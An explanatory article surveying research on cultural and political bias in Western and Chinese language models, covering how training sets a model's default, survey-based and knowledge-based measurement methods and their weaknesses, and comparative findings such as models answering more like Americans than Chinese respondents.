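# Cultural and worldview bias in Western and non-Western language models, and the loss of diversity across them

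## What does it mean to say that a language model has a worldview?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek, made by a Chinese company of the same name, run on these models. People everywhere ask them moral, political and everyday questions. The answers reflect assumptions about things like what a grown child owes a parent, which public figures deserve praise, or which country the question is about. Those assumptions fit some societies better than others, and researchers call this mismatch cultural bias.

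Saying that a language model has a "worldview" means that its answers lean the same way across many questions and repetitions. The word is loose, and using it does not imply that the model has beliefs.

### How a text predictor comes to have a default

Developers make a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they start with random settings and adjust them on a very large body of text until the model predicts well how a document continues. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the American company Anthropic, points out that predicting the next line of a Barack Obama speech, or of a quarrel on a web forum, requires some model of what the speaker believes and wants. A base model can therefore continue a text in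 the manner of many different people, if enough people like them appear in its training text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers first train it on requests paired with good example answers. Then they have people or automated raters compare alternative answers, and adjust the model toward the kind the raters prefer. Raters bring their own culture to these comparisons. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative human labellers and almost entirely English data among the weaknesses of the standard method. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it does explain why a system trained on text from so many people tends to answer in one recognisable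 voice.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from ageing parents. An answer that starts from the user's career would be just as fluent as one that starts from their duty to their parents. Training makes one of these answers more probable, whether or not anyone intended it. The values, examples or viewpoint a model gives when the user doesn't specify a culture are its cultural default.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show that fine-tuning on a popular public dataset can be enough to set a model's worldview. They fine-tuned two copies of the same small base model from Meta's Llama 3 family, each on a different dataset, then asked each copy 50 questions about immigration and classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the average probability of a neutral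 answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks for teaching models to follow instructions, changed that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

### Four things that go by the name of cultural bias

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "worldview" for four different findings: what information a model can give about a culture, which values its answers express, how its answers assess contested political matters, and what it refuses to discuss or leaves out.

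Knowledge is the easiest to define. A model "knows" a local fact if some way of asking brings out the right answer. But a model may do badly on questions in a local language because it handles that language badly. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates language ability from cultural knowledge by using questions about local culture and questions with no cultural content, each in English and in the local language. Subtracting the gap between the two languages on the neutral questions from the gap on the cultural ones estimates how much the local language improves access to local knowledge. Across 13 locales and roughly 80 models, the result favoured the local language in nearly every setting. Poor scores in a local language therefore often reflect weak command of the language rather than missing facts about the culture.

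Values differ from factual beliefs because facts alone don't settle what someone ought to do. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two questions about immigration. What the current rate is is a factual question, and whether a country should stop immigration is a question of value. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) provides an example of value bias. It audited three leading models on ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries and scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Overall, the models' advice was more individualist than the survey answers, with the widest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers and closer to a traditional stereotype of the country that current answers no longer support.

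Political judgement concerns named people, parties, governments and disputes. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had a range of models describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, and concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its makers' worldview. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and found that both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Both findings can be true, because describing a politician is a different task from rating the statement that children should learn loyalty to their country. A model could easily come out "American" on the moral questionnaires and "Chinese" in its descriptions of politicians.

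A model's worldview can also include what it leaves out. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, and answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. American models also have gaps. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, nearly all of them American. It reported in *An Export We Don’t Want* that they refused, on average, 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. Two of the ten refused none of these requests, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article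 *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

The four can interfere with one another's measurement. Five of the twenty models that Haslett and colleagues tested would not answer some survey questions at all, such as whether abortion is justifiable. A refusal can't be scored as an opinion, so part of the comparison of values excludes those models.

### WEIRD people

Discussions of cultural bias rely heavily on WEIRD, an acronym from psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, used it for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They criticised researchers for studying mostly WEIRD subjects and publishing the results as findings about people in general. In the leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold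 about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses.

Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparisons across societies in visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other areas, and found that WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) subjects were frequently outliers. Language models raise a similar problem, because they are built mostly from one part of humanity's text and ratings and then offered to everyone as general assistants.

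People often use "WEIRD" more broadly than its definition (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) allows. Japan, for example, meets every criterion except the first. Henrich and colleagues also compared Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. They set aside surveys of personal values, because everybody already expected values to vary, and concentrated on traits that psychologists had assumed to be universal. A claim that a model has "WEIRD values" therefore needs evidence from a source other than their 2010 review.

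### Why "Western" and "non-Western" are crude labels

Researchers can't measure a culture directly, so they measure a proxy for it. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) looked at 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to separate one culture from another. *CultureMINE* (2026), a larger survey, classified papers by their main proxy, which was language in 72.8%, country or region in 22.2%, and something else in 5%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 36% because the two surveys cover different sets of papers.

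Country is a poor stand-in for culture because values vary more within countries than between them. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's 1980 framework, the best-known one for measuring cultural values, and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Some borders never followed cultural lines. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience, so "Nigerian values" is an average over peoples whose own traditions often matter more than national institutions do.

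Part of the 80% must reflect individual differences in personality rather than culture, and the framework covers only a handful of work-related values. Even if differences between countries account for a modest share of the variation, national averages can still differ clearly, and it is reasonable to compare them when one system answers a whole population. But the figure does rule out treating a national average as the view of any particular user.

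Haslett and colleagues' data show that "answers like a Chinese person" is an imprecise standard. On one of their two questionnaires, which covers moral concerns such as loyalty, purity and equality, the average Chinese response pattern was slightly closer to individual American respondents than to individual Chinese ones. All twenty models leaned further toward the Americans than that average did, so the finding of a skew still holds. On the other questionnaire, drawn from the World Values Survey, the averages were as expected.

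Language is also an imprecise proxy for culture. French is an official language in 29 countries, and a model that answers a French question with facts about France doesn't help a user in Haiti. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reported this pattern within several languages. Answers in Spanish over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua.

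The labels "Western" and "non-Western" are just as loose when they describe models. All five non-Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study are American, and "non-Western" in such comparisons often means Chinese, which leaves out most of the non-Western world. Labelling a model by its country of origin also fails to distinguish the company that built it from the country's government and population. Chinese regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but a model could comply fully and still be a poor match for the views Chinese people express in surveys.

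### What a model offers and what it can do

In Japan pumpkins are mostly green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered "green", so the model contained the information but did not use it by default.

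Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test around this gap. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the date of the constitution, without naming any country, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. For the 11 languages other than English they computed

bias toward the US = observed share of responses containing the US answer − share expected from local answers that happen to match it.

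Subtracting the expected rate matters because some local answers are the same as the US answer. For example, the test lists 21 as the legal drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses against an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. In 6.5% of responses, models replaced the local fact with the American one, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the American date of 17 September 1787. In another 17.5%, models gave the correct local answer and added the American one unprompted.

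Models answer questions much better when the prompt names the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with English versions that opened with a line such as "I live in Turkey". Models usually scored more than ten percentage points higher on the versions that named the country. But when models wrote short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped.

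Models' ability to predict people's views is also limited, sometimes in unexpected places. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that when models were asked to predict survey answers, their predictions moved in roughly the right direction for India, China and Arabic-speaking respondents, whose answers differ from English-speaking norms in several ways at once. The models did worse for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the needed adjustment was small and selective. It seems easier for a model to roughly describe a distant culture than to distinguish between similar ones.

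A study's results mean different things depending on whether it measures a model's ability to express a worldview or the worldview it expresses by default. A persona prompt, an instruction such as "answer as a Chinese national", tests ability. Most users write no such instruction, so they get the default. A model can pass every test of ability and still never offer a Nigerian user a Nigerian view unless the user asks for one.

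### One model and all of them

The measures described so far compare one model's answers with those of some population and report the distance. They do not measure the range of views across models. Suppose the world holds three main views on a question, and there are three models. If each model favours a different view, all three are biased, but someone who consults them all will meet every view. If all three favour the same view, each may get the same bias score as before, but the other two views are missing. Models can also lack both bias and diversity, if each presents all three views evenly and in nearly the same words.

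Researchers distinguish within-model diversity, the range of views that one model gives over many answers, from between-model diversity, the differences from one model to the next. Studies give mixed evidence on between-model diversity. On the World Values Survey items, Haslett and colleagues found that the models' shared lean toward American answers was about ten times as large as the effect of country of origin on that lean. In a test using political figures, Buyl and colleagues found that American models differed from each other on progressive values and that Chinese models split between an international and a domestic focus. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports the Board's point that many apps run on a handful of underlying models. The number of products on the market is therefore a poor guide to the range of views, since apps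 with different names and owners may share the same default.

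## How is a model's cultural bias measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers measure cultural bias mainly by giving the model a questionnaire written for people, testing its knowledge of a culture, or analysing text it writes freely. Questionnaires are the most common choice because researchers can compare the model's answers with those already given by thousands of people in many countries.

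### Giving a model a human survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) has about 290 questions on religion, family, politics, migration and other subjects. Interviewers put them to representative samples of adults, mostly face to face in people's homes. Studies of cultural bias in models usually use the seventh wave, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, so the human answers they compare models with are already several years old.

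The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2) has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. Hofstede's questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, has 24 questions. Formulas turn the answers into country scores on six dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity", avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence.

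Haslett and colleagues tested twenty models with the MFQ-2 and 19 WVS questions. The WVS questions ask how justifiable an action such as divorce or euthanasia is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers told each model to reply only with a number. A model's answer can change from one run to the next, so they gave each survey 20 times in every condition and averaged the ratings. They then compared each model's 19 average WVS ratings with the 19 answers of each of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

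### Turning ratings into a similarity score

Suppose a model rates three items 5, 3 and 1. Population P gives average ratings of 4, 3 and 2, and population Q gives 3, 5 and 1. Subtracting each list's mean, which is 3 in all three cases, leaves the pattern of preferences.

| | Ratings | After subtracting the mean | Cosine with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −2 | |
| Population P | 4, 3, 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 |
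| Population Q | 3, 5, 1 | 0, 2, −2 | 0.5 |

The cosine treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the lists item by item, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

cosine with P = (2×1 + 0×0 + (−2)×(−1)) / (√8 × √2) = 4/4 = 1.0

cosine with Q = (2×0 + 0×2 + (−2)×(−2)) / (√8 × √8) = 4/8 = 0.5

A score of 1 means the same pattern, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite pattern. Without centring, the two scores would be 0.97 and 0.89, because ratings from 1 to 5 are all positive and any two raw lists therefore point in roughly the same direction. Centring also removes the effect of a person's habit of rating everything high or low, which has little to do with their priorities.

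But centring discards information. The model scores a perfect 1.0 with P, although they differ by a point on two of the three items. A population that answered 5, 4 and 3 would also score 1.0, even though it gives the last item a 3 and the model gives it a 1.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the answers with those of 90 countries. The model's answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's (a correlation is the same calculation as the centred cosine), yet on most items its position was more extreme than any country's. Some of this is expected when a single respondent is compared with national averages, because averaging pulls a country towards the middle. Many individual Germans would also fall outside the range of national averages. Pourdavood chose the questions on which countries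 disagree most, so the result applies to divisive topics.

Averages also hide disagreement. Population Q's average of 3 on the first item could mean that everyone answered 3, or that half answered 1 and half answered 5. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) addresses this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method uses the pattern of agreement among respondents to estimate how far they share a set of answers, and gives more weight to those who agree more with the group. Across ten countries and twelve domains of the WVS, models often failed to produce a coherent consensus or produced one that was too uniform.

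Some studies instead measure the distance between a model's raw scores and a country's real ones. This shows whether the model's scores are too high or too low, but it can favor a model whose answers stay near the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every Hofstede dimension. A country whose real score is near the middle then looks well represented, even though the model barely distinguishes it from other countries.

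### The 2023 comparisons and what followed

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, were among the first to compare a language model's answers with those of people around the world. They gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey (WVS) and sampled 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national survey collects. They then compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The United States and Uruguay were closest to GPT, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Across the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT tended to resemble the more distant nations less (r = −0.70). It also tended to resemble nations with higher income per head more (r = 0.85), so it is hard to tell from these data whether GPT is biased toward Western countries or toward rich ones.

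The same researchers also gave GPT a task that doesn't ask for opinions. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. Across 1,100 runs of 20 such triads, GPT's pairings were closest to those of respondents from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

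In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined WVS questions with others from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, records the distribution of answers in each country. According to Pourdavood's summary, they found that models under-represented the views of non-Western nations. Later researchers, including some of the method's critics, have used the dataset widely.

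These results are for models that are now outdated. Follow-up studies have covered more models and languages. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, tested five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and the answers from all five resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, added the Chinese model Qwen and the multilingual model BLOOM, and also checked whether answers conflicted with human rights principles. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 Hofstede and WVS items.

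Pourdavood's 2026 results again placed the model's survey answers closest to those of northern European and English-speaking countries. The United States ranked only 14th in closeness, so "American" is a poor description of those answers.

### Testing what a model knows about a culture

Knowledge tests have an answer key, which should make them easier to trust. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six Chinese and four American models on 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture, with web search turned off. The 456 multiple-choice, 144 fill-in-the-blank and 29 short-answer questions covered subjects such as history, poetry, opera and famous figures. Chinese models scored higher on average in all three formats, by 6.5, 10.7 and 16.4 percentage points respectively.

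The widening gap suggests that multiple choice hides differences in knowledge, since a model can recognise an answer that it could not have produced. GPT-5.1 scored 89.7% on multiple choice and 20.7% on short answers. However, the test has only 29 questions, so each is worth 3.4 points. GPT-5.1 also strongly affects the American average, which covers only four models. If it had scored 60% on short answers, the gap there would have been under 7 points instead of 16.4.

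Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Two specialists in Chinese language and literature marked each short answer, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.1 lost a mark for a clear error, offering "River Snow" as a poem about the winter solstice. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost one because both markers thought its account of the origin of the imperial calendar was too brief, so the test partly measures style.

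Recent tests of other cultures also show how much multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's knowledge. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about food that includes images, reports scores of 94–97% for leading models on standard multiple-choice questions. When the models had to identify the sub-region a dish came from, still with four options, they scored 38–56%, where guessing would give 25%. Further checks suggested that the models relied on visual shortcuts rather than reasoning about the cuisine.

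*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used open-ended questions instead of multiple choice for part of its test. Human graders gave each answer up to two points each for accuracy, cultural richness, quality of the Igbo and fit to the situation. Google's Gemini scored five times as high on knowledge as the next best model. The marks for accuracy and richness were almost identical, which the paper attributes to the rule that detail built on a false premise can't count as depth. That rule is reasonable, but it means the two marks give little more information than one.

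*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether a model captures how cultures relate to one another. For example, a person may not know the national dish of Laos but would expect it to have something in common with Thai food. The study covered eight models and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each domain, it put the same question about 170 countries to each model and recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer. It then compared these probabilities between countries to map which ones each model treats as alike.

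Two numbers describe each map, one for how many distinct patterns it contains and one for how strongly countries agree. Currency has many patterns and little overlap between countries. Religion has a few dominant patterns, with countries grouped into separate blocks. Food should have many patterns, as well as clusters of countries that share ingredients and cooking styles.

*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, reports that all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unrelated to its neighbours'. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version.

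The human benchmark is less solid than the mathematics. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They too put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency. The study's classification assumes that cuisines cluster, so the ranking alone doesn't establish that they do. The study also left out the large commercial models and ran entirely in English.

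The study did check its measure against a practical task, which few studies of this kind do. In 1,200 simulated conversations, GPT-4o played users based on ten real volunteers while six models recommended recipes. The Llama models, which had done well on cultural structure, also asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model had produced it. Their ranking broadly matched the automated judge's, though the volunteers found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

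### Analysing what a model writes

People ask chatbots for advice, explanations and stories far more often than they ask them to rate divorce from 1 to 10, so some researchers measure the values in a model's answers to everyday requests. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used personal dilemmas. Pourdavood rewrote each survey question as a request for help. The question about homosexuality, for example, became a request from a parent whose son had just come out.

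Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and language models to write morals for summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language. They machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The experiment therefore tests what models can express when asked, rather than their cultural default.

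Software converted each moral into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine between two lists again measured their similarity. The morals people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to individual human morals than those of two people writing in the same language were to each other. Yet the two models' morals varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

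A model that always gives the central answer from a varied set will score well on similarity while losing the variety, because that answer is fairly close to every other answer in the set. Readers may not mind the loss. In a survey of more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, participants consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even though they slightly favoured human morals from their own culture over those from elsewhere.

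The models clearly reduced the variety found among people, but the data are only weak evidence that they reduced differences between cultures in particular. Most of the human variety in this dataset lies between individuals. Two people who shared a language wrote morals only 0.011 more alike than two who did not, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

Free text also lets researchers start from what people themselves consider important. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) asked people in nine countries which practices, objects or other attributes of their culture mattered most, then compared the replies with what models emphasise. One Brazilian answered "accents", and another named family, education and financial difficulty. Two French participants mentioned berets. A model that mentions berets may be repeating a stereotype, but some French people repeat it too, so researchers need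 human answers to judge how much emphasis is appropriate.

### Does the answer survive a change of format?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize survey methods most directly in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is roughly the typical gap between a country and the international average.

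A second experiment tested the models' values indirectly by having them judge pairs of cover letters with the same content but a different cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had smaller effects, though they were statistically significant on most dimensions.

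Earlier work reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one side. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time, and the ranking disappeared.

They conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. That may be premature, because a neutral option can also hide a lean that would show up when a task requires a choice, such as which of two applicants to interview. Both results describe real behaviour, and a study needs to use the format closest to the situation its conclusions are about.

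Format effects are worse in some tests than in others. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), models chose among ten culturally different responses to a dilemma, and the order of the options made a negligible difference. Khan and colleagues themselves say that survey-based evaluation is not fundamentally invalid. They also criticize using a few dimensions to represent a whole culture, which is a problem when studying people as well. A country's scores on one or two Hofstede dimensions are a poor guide to how it groups with other countries on all six.

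Human answers depend on wording too. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important. They endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation involving political freedom without relying on the term. The researchers suspect that the phrase was unfamiliar. If so, a model that matched the first answers would be reproducing a misunderstanding of the question.

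Repeated sampling, the usual defence, only averages out chance differences between runs, and some models' answers vary little anyway. Pourdavood asked each survey question five times at a setting that allows a lot of randomness. Of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, 40 got the same answer every time. But a model can answer one version of a question consistently and still give a different, equally consistent answer to another version. Only varying the wording, order and scale can reveal this kind of error. Khan and colleagues ran their main tests with randomness set to the minimum, so chance is unlikely to explain the shifts they found.

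Refusals also distort the comparison, because models tend to refuse the contested questions that best separate cultures. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 15% of the time in Pourdavood's survey. Haslett and colleagues lost five models to refusals without persona prompts and three with them, but one of the three, Yi-34B, was not among the five. Their results with and without personas therefore come from different groups of models.

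### When names and wording pass for culture

Names and objects can make a story look Chinese without showing that the model has drawn on anything deeper than the language of the request. An example is a story in Chinese about a woman called Grandma Li who uses an abacus, compared with a story in English about Ms Brown. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such details can mislead, using 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The outputs included stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations.

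Software picked out 4,562 cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants or the Moon Festival, and rated their relevance to each of the three language contexts from 1 to 7. In every language and genre, the markers scored highest for relevance to the context of the language the model was writing in, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. From this result alone, an ordinary audit might have concluded that the models adapt well to culture.

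Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess which language each marker came from. With the original wording, its accuracy averaged 99.1% across the three languages. Accuracy fell to 72.1% after they translated the markers into English, and to 55.8% after they also replaced names with a neutral token. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance came from wording and names.

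Names can be real cultural content, so replacing "Beijing" with a blank removes a fact about the setting as well as a clue to the language. The test therefore cannot show exactly how much of the apparent grounding was false. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the stories and news reports. The audit does establish that recognising the source language differs from finding cultural understanding, and that a study needs a control to tell them apart.

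A control that works in one language may fail in another. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues deleted protagonists' names and explicitly gendered words, then checked whether a classifier could still identify the protagonist as male or female. Its performance dropped sharply in English and Chinese but barely changed in French, where adjectives and participles still indicate gender.

### Who judges the free text?

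Open-ended tasks avoid answer scales and option order, but they produce thousands of texts that need interpreting, usually by another language model. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. Pourdavood had Claude Sonnet 4 place its own advice on the original survey scales. A human coder who checked 40 of the 715 responses agreed almost perfectly with its ratings, with an average difference of less than a fifth of a scale point. In the audit by Feng and colleagues, human and automated ratings of cultural relevance correlated at only 0.56 and differed by about two points on a seven-point scale.

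Wu and Piper's results depended heavily on which model was the judge. They had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with any of ten basic values from a standard psychological scheme. With GPT-4o as the judge, 35.9% of human-written morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of model-written morals. With Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Human-written morals fit the scheme less often under both judges, but the percentages differed so widely that only the direction of the difference is safe to use.

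## Do Chinese and American models express different moral values?

Chinese and American models express somewhat different moral values, but both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. The main evidence comes from Haslett and colleagues, who tested ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu.

Each model answered both of the study's surveys, the MFQ-2 and 19 questions from the WVS, in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona and no persona. The human sample for the MFQ-2 was much smaller than for the WVS, with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents. The main comparison used no persona and compared American respondents with the models' answers in English, and Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese. This gave the models a chance to answer more like Chinese respondents when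 questioned in Chinese.

On the WVS, the models' average cosine similarity to Americans was still 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. The country where a model was built changed that gap by only 0.03:

gap for American models ≈ 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315

gap for Chinese models ≈ 0.30 − 0.015 = 0.285

On the MFQ-2 the gap was about 0.18, and model origin made no detectable difference to it.

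Haslett and colleagues conclude that all twenty models answered more like Americans, which slightly overstates the WVS results. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 refused some questions with or without a persona, so at most 18 models contributed to any WVS result, and the main comparison included 15.

### Which questions produce the skew

To find the source of the skew, the researchers left out one part of a survey at a time and recalculated the gap. On the MFQ-2, only the statements about care, such as avoiding harm to others, moved the models' answers closer to those of Americans. Without these statements, the gap shrank by 0.056, about a third. Americans and models both rated care above every other moral concern, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. The researchers suspect that training models to be harmless contributes to this.

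Leaving out either loyalty or authority widened the gap, so the models' answers on those subjects were not what brought them closer to Americans, even though a Chinese–American divide might seem more likely there.

On the WVS, four questions mattered most.

| Action | Chinese respondents, compared with Americans | Reduction in the gap when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Less justifiable | 0.028 |
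| Corporal punishment | More justifiable | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | Less justifiable | 0.019 |
| Taking government benefits illicitly | More justifiable | 0.018 |

Even the question about homosexuality accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, and those about abortion and divorce account for less, so the skew doesn't depend on any single question. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the reverse of what their origin would suggest.

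Personal advice shows a similar pattern. The three American models audited in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* leaned furthest toward individualism in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but leaned away from it in dilemmas about authority at work. Although the audit included no Chinese models, it suggests that "American values" is too broad a term for a skew concentrated in certain subjects.

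### What a Chinese prompt or persona changes

On the WVS, matching the survey language to the respondents' country raised similarity by 0.042 on average, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. Switching from English to Chinese moves a model toward Chinese respondents and away from American ones, so the gap between its similarity to the two groups narrows by twice 0.042, or about 0.08. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona also narrows the gap by about 0.08.

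Each switch therefore removes about a quarter of the gap. Haslett and colleagues call this a slight mitigation, which seems a little dismissive, though the models remained closer to Americans overall. On the MFQ-2, each switch had a smaller effect, about 0.03.

Chinese models were no better than American models at adopting a Chinese persona on the WVS. If anything, American models' answers moved slightly further toward those of Chinese respondents when the models were told to answer as a Chinese national.

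### Studies that find a divide

Several comparisons find that models differ by country of origin. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently prioritise individualistic values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models favour relational ones such as "Harmony". *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* describes a similar split in how models handle culturally sensitive situations. GPT-4 and Claude were more individualist and direct, while DeepSeek and Qwen were more collectivist and relied more on context.

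Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on one or more of Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. Agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned, for example, counted as rejecting unequal power. The American models generally agreed with that statement and the Chinese models tended to disagree.

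When the researchers combined the two models from each country, the two groups differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do on all six dimensions. But the researchers had first removed every statement on which the two groups gave the same answer, then stretched the remaining scores to fit a scale from 0 to 100. After these steps, only the direction of the differences is meaningful, not their size.

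The scores for all the relevant statements look much less tidy. Here each model answers in the main language of its home country:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement ("masculinity") | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
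| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On all six dimensions, the two American models differ from each other more than the American and Chinese averages do. The same is true of the two Chinese models on every dimension except individualism, where their scores are identical. With only two models per country, it is hard to attribute much of the variation to nationality.

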